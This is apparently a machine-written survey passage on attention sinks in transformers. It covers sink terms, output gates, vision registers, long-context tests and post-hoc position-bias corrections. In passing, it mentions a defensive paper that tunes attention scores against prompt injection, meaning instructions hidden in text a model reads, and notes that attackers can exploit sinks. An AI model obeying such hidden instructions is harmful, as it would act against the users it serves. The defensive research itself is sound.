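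*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) measured the benefit of the sink term in models of 10 million to 350 million parameters that differed only in their attention mechanism. The sink term lowered the validation loss by 0.0185 in the smallest models, which is a fall of about 2% in perplexity. In the largest models, the improvement was 0.0103 with a standard error of 0.0084, so it could be due to chance.

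A learned sink term doesn't always remove the sink on BOS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b still has one, whose strength varies from layer to layer. The variation may arise because every other layer limits attention to a window of 128 tokens, which often excludes BOS. They suggest that the model still relies on massive activations at BOS because its sink term has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to the head's output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the extra 1 has no value vector either, and it nearly eliminated the sink in Kaul and colleagues' small model.

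The term also doesn't guarantee that a model uses all parts of a long text equally well. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' tests, MiMo-V2-Flash often failed to solve problems in the middle of a text that it could solve when they were at the end.

The sink term also changes how a model responds to other attempts at control. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned adjustments to attention scores to make models more robust to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Subtracting 2 from every token's score has no effect in an ordinary head, but in a gpt-oss head with b_h = 0 and three tokens that score 0, it reduces the total attention to those tokens from 0.75 to 0.29. The paper therefore adjusts the sink term as well.

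### A gate on the attention output

A gate leaves softmax unchanged and shrinks the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute it as

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is the attention output, X is the normalised residual stream vector of the token that is attending, W is a learned matrix and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If an entry of XW is −3, the gate multiplies the matching entry of the output by 0.047. The head can then output almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

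They compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. All of these models trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On the output, one value per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
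| On the output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| On the output, restricted to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate with one value per head added just 1.6 million and lowered perplexity much more. Gating slowed the models by less than 2%.

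Removing the sink doesn't account for the whole gain. A gate that can't go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map, and the gate adds a non-linear step between them.

It matters which token controls the gate. A gate on the value vectors has a setting for token j that depends only on token j, so it can't open for one query and close for another. The head in Gemma 7B that acts only after an apostrophe needs that ability, so a value gate wouldn't remove its need for a sink. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a fall of more than a third. The gate still reduces activations much more than it reduces that attention.

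A value gate has a different use, which Wang calls noise filtering. It can weaken value vectors that carry irrelevant information, no matter which token attends to them. In Wang's largest models, using a value gate alongside the sink term lowered the loss by a further 0.0089, about as much as the sink term had.

The output gate acts after softmax, so it can't directly change the attention weights in its own layer. More likely, training no longer rewards a sink once the gate can silence the head. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, argue that the gate also weakens sink-related patterns in particular. They compared attention outputs before and after the gate in a model with about 1 billion parameters. Measured by squared size, the gate kept 4.7% of the patterns closely aligned with sinks and 4.4% of the weakly aligned ones, so it shrank both about equally. The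 closely aligned patterns lost more only after the researchers standardised each dimension, when they kept 74% of their strength compared with 94.5% for the weakly aligned ones.

Gating also made training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. At a peak learning rate of 0.008, the ungated model failed to converge, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.078. The researchers suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors. The benefit for language modelling may shrink with more training. In 28-layer models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130.

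For long texts, they first trained both of these 28-layer models on contexts of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that changes RoPE's rotation angles. These are the scores on RULER, a test of long-context skills:

| Text length | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
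| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models performed equally well at 32,000 tokens, so the sink itself doesn't seem to have harmed long-context performance. After the change to RoPE, the gated model performed much better. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an ungated model relies on sinks to regulate its attention and that the sinks can't adapt to the new angles without retraining.

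According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 both use this kind of gate.

### Register tokens in image models

In image models, the usual remedy is to add extra tokens that serve as the attention sink. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large vision transformers turned some background patches into tokens with unusually long vectors. These tokens held information about the whole image and had lost much of the detail of their own patch. The researchers added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. The registers took over the role of the unusual patches, and the attention maps became much cleaner.

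Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that an existing model can get a similar benefit without retraining. They found a small set of neurons that produce the large activations, then moved those activations from the image patches to an extra, untrained token.

Registers move sinks rather than removing them, and a register with a long value vector still adds something to every token that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues therefore recommend a gate to replace sinks that let a head do nothing, and a register for sinks that spread information about the image to other tokens.

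### A test for million-token contexts

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts texts of up to one million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and has no softmax weights. The other 24 use gated softmax attention. Its developers report benchmark scores at the million-token length but not how much attention goes to the first token.

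In September 2026, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin set out to fill this gap in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* They trained models with about 1 million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. They didn't run any model on a million tokens, so they leave the question in their title open.

Adding a gate lowered the first token's average share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%. This difference is inconclusive, because the share in the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three random seeds. The gate did halve the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2. Its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so it had hardly learned to close. The result is therefore weak evidence about gates that have had enough training.

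The two models that imitated Kimi K3's mix of layers can't be used to answer the question either. They found a value stored earlier in the sequence about 6% of the time, below the 8.3% expected from guessing. Their linear layers lacked a correction step that the real model has.

A more informative comparison changed only the training objective. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the loss covered every position and 4.9% when it covered only the final answer, although both models retrieved about a third of the answers. This agrees with the no-op account of sinks. But the model with the answer-only loss also learned from far fewer predictions, and less training can weaken a sink.

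Rizwan and colleagues also conclude that sinks and position bias change independently, because the gated model had the weaker sink but the stronger preference for the end of the text. Their figures for that preference conflict. In one place, the gated model's recall at 768 tokens rises from about 22% at the start to 50% at the end. In another, it is 35.7% for the first quarter of the text and 35.9% for the last.

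### Correcting a trained model

Most users can't retrain a language model, so they need corrections that work on an existing one. One approach estimates how much attention each position receives regardless of content, then corrects for it. Suppose an early document receives 0.04 of the attention where documents usually get 0.02, and a late document receives 0.06 where they usually get 0.07. The late document has the higher raw score, but subtracting the usual amounts gives 0.02 for the early document and −0.01 for the late one. Dividing by the usual amounts instead gives 2 and 0.86, so both methods rank the early document first.

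*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether this correction could speed up attention sorting. This method measures how much attention each document gets as the model starts its answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use information best. Repeating the sort improves the result but takes longer. The researchers hoped that one corrected sort would do as well as five ordinary ones.

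They used contexts of about 28,000 tokens in which one document held the answer, with 600 questions for each model:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 32K version | Llama 2 7B, YaRN 64K version |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with bias correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference in the first model, where a single ordinary sort already put the right document almost at the end. In the second model, which strongly favours recent text, it closed 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too optimistic, because Tang and colleagues chose each model's settings using the test questions.

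They conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias. But their estimate of the bias may have been poor, and repeated sorting measures documents in several positions, which may average out some of the bias. The experiment therefore shows that this correction isn't enough, but not that every correction would fail. Sorting also leaves the model's position bias in place and only arranges the text to suit it.

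Tang and colleagues also describe a proposal to rescale the attention that goes to the first token. If that token has a weight of 0.8 and the others share 0.2, halving its weight and rescaling the total to one raises the others' share to 0.33. Every other token gains by the same factor, so within that head the ratio of attention between a passage on page 15 and one on page 2 doesn't change. If the first token is a no-op sink, the main effect is to make the head's output larger. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' scaling experiment, larger attention outputs shifted influence towards the start of the text, which wouldn't obviously help a passage in the middle.

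That experiment is still one of the better examples of control, because theory predicted the direction of the shift, though not its size.

Other training-free edits target massive activations. According to Su and colleagues, Shi and colleagues weakened sinks and improved performance by suppressing the affected dimensions from the layer where massive activations arise. Such edits have to be selective, because models can depend on their massive activations. When the aim is only to study a model, correcting the measurement, as Delisle and Tan's bypass does for SAEs, is safer.

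Training on examples with relevant information at many positions addresses the bias more directly. Wu and colleagues' small networks could learn almost any position preference from their data, as long as they had a positional encoding. This suggests that such training could reduce the bias in language models, but we can't tell from such small networks how well it would work on long documents.

### What removing a bias can cost

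Some sinks are useful. They may mark groups of tokens for later layers or carry information about a whole image, and a remedy designed for no-op sinks could disrupt these functions. In Sun and colleagues (2026), dividing the same total attention capacity into fewer, larger heads made sinks stronger and improved perplexity. This doesn't show that the stronger sinks caused the improvement, because larger heads may help in other ways.

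A model can also come to depend on whatever serves as its attention sink. A model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first position failed without it. Gu and colleagues found that removing an artificial sink (a learned sink token or key bias) after training significantly reduced performance. Developers therefore have to use the same format and components in deployment as in training.

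Su and colleagues report that Softpick, a function that departs further from softmax, reduced the sink rate to 0% in models with 340 million parameters. But they warn that some replacements for softmax spread attention too evenly for tasks that need a sharp focus, and that new functions may not work with the fast software written for ordinary softmax. Leaving sinks in place is also risky, since researchers have shown that attackers can exploit them.

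A fix that targets one mechanism may fail if another mechanism can produce the same bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that if designers remove one component that helps create an attention sink, the model may learn during training to create it with others. Edits to a trained model are similarly limited, because they work only if the model uses the component they target. For example, removing query biases weakens the sink in GPT-2, but Llama 2 has no query biases.
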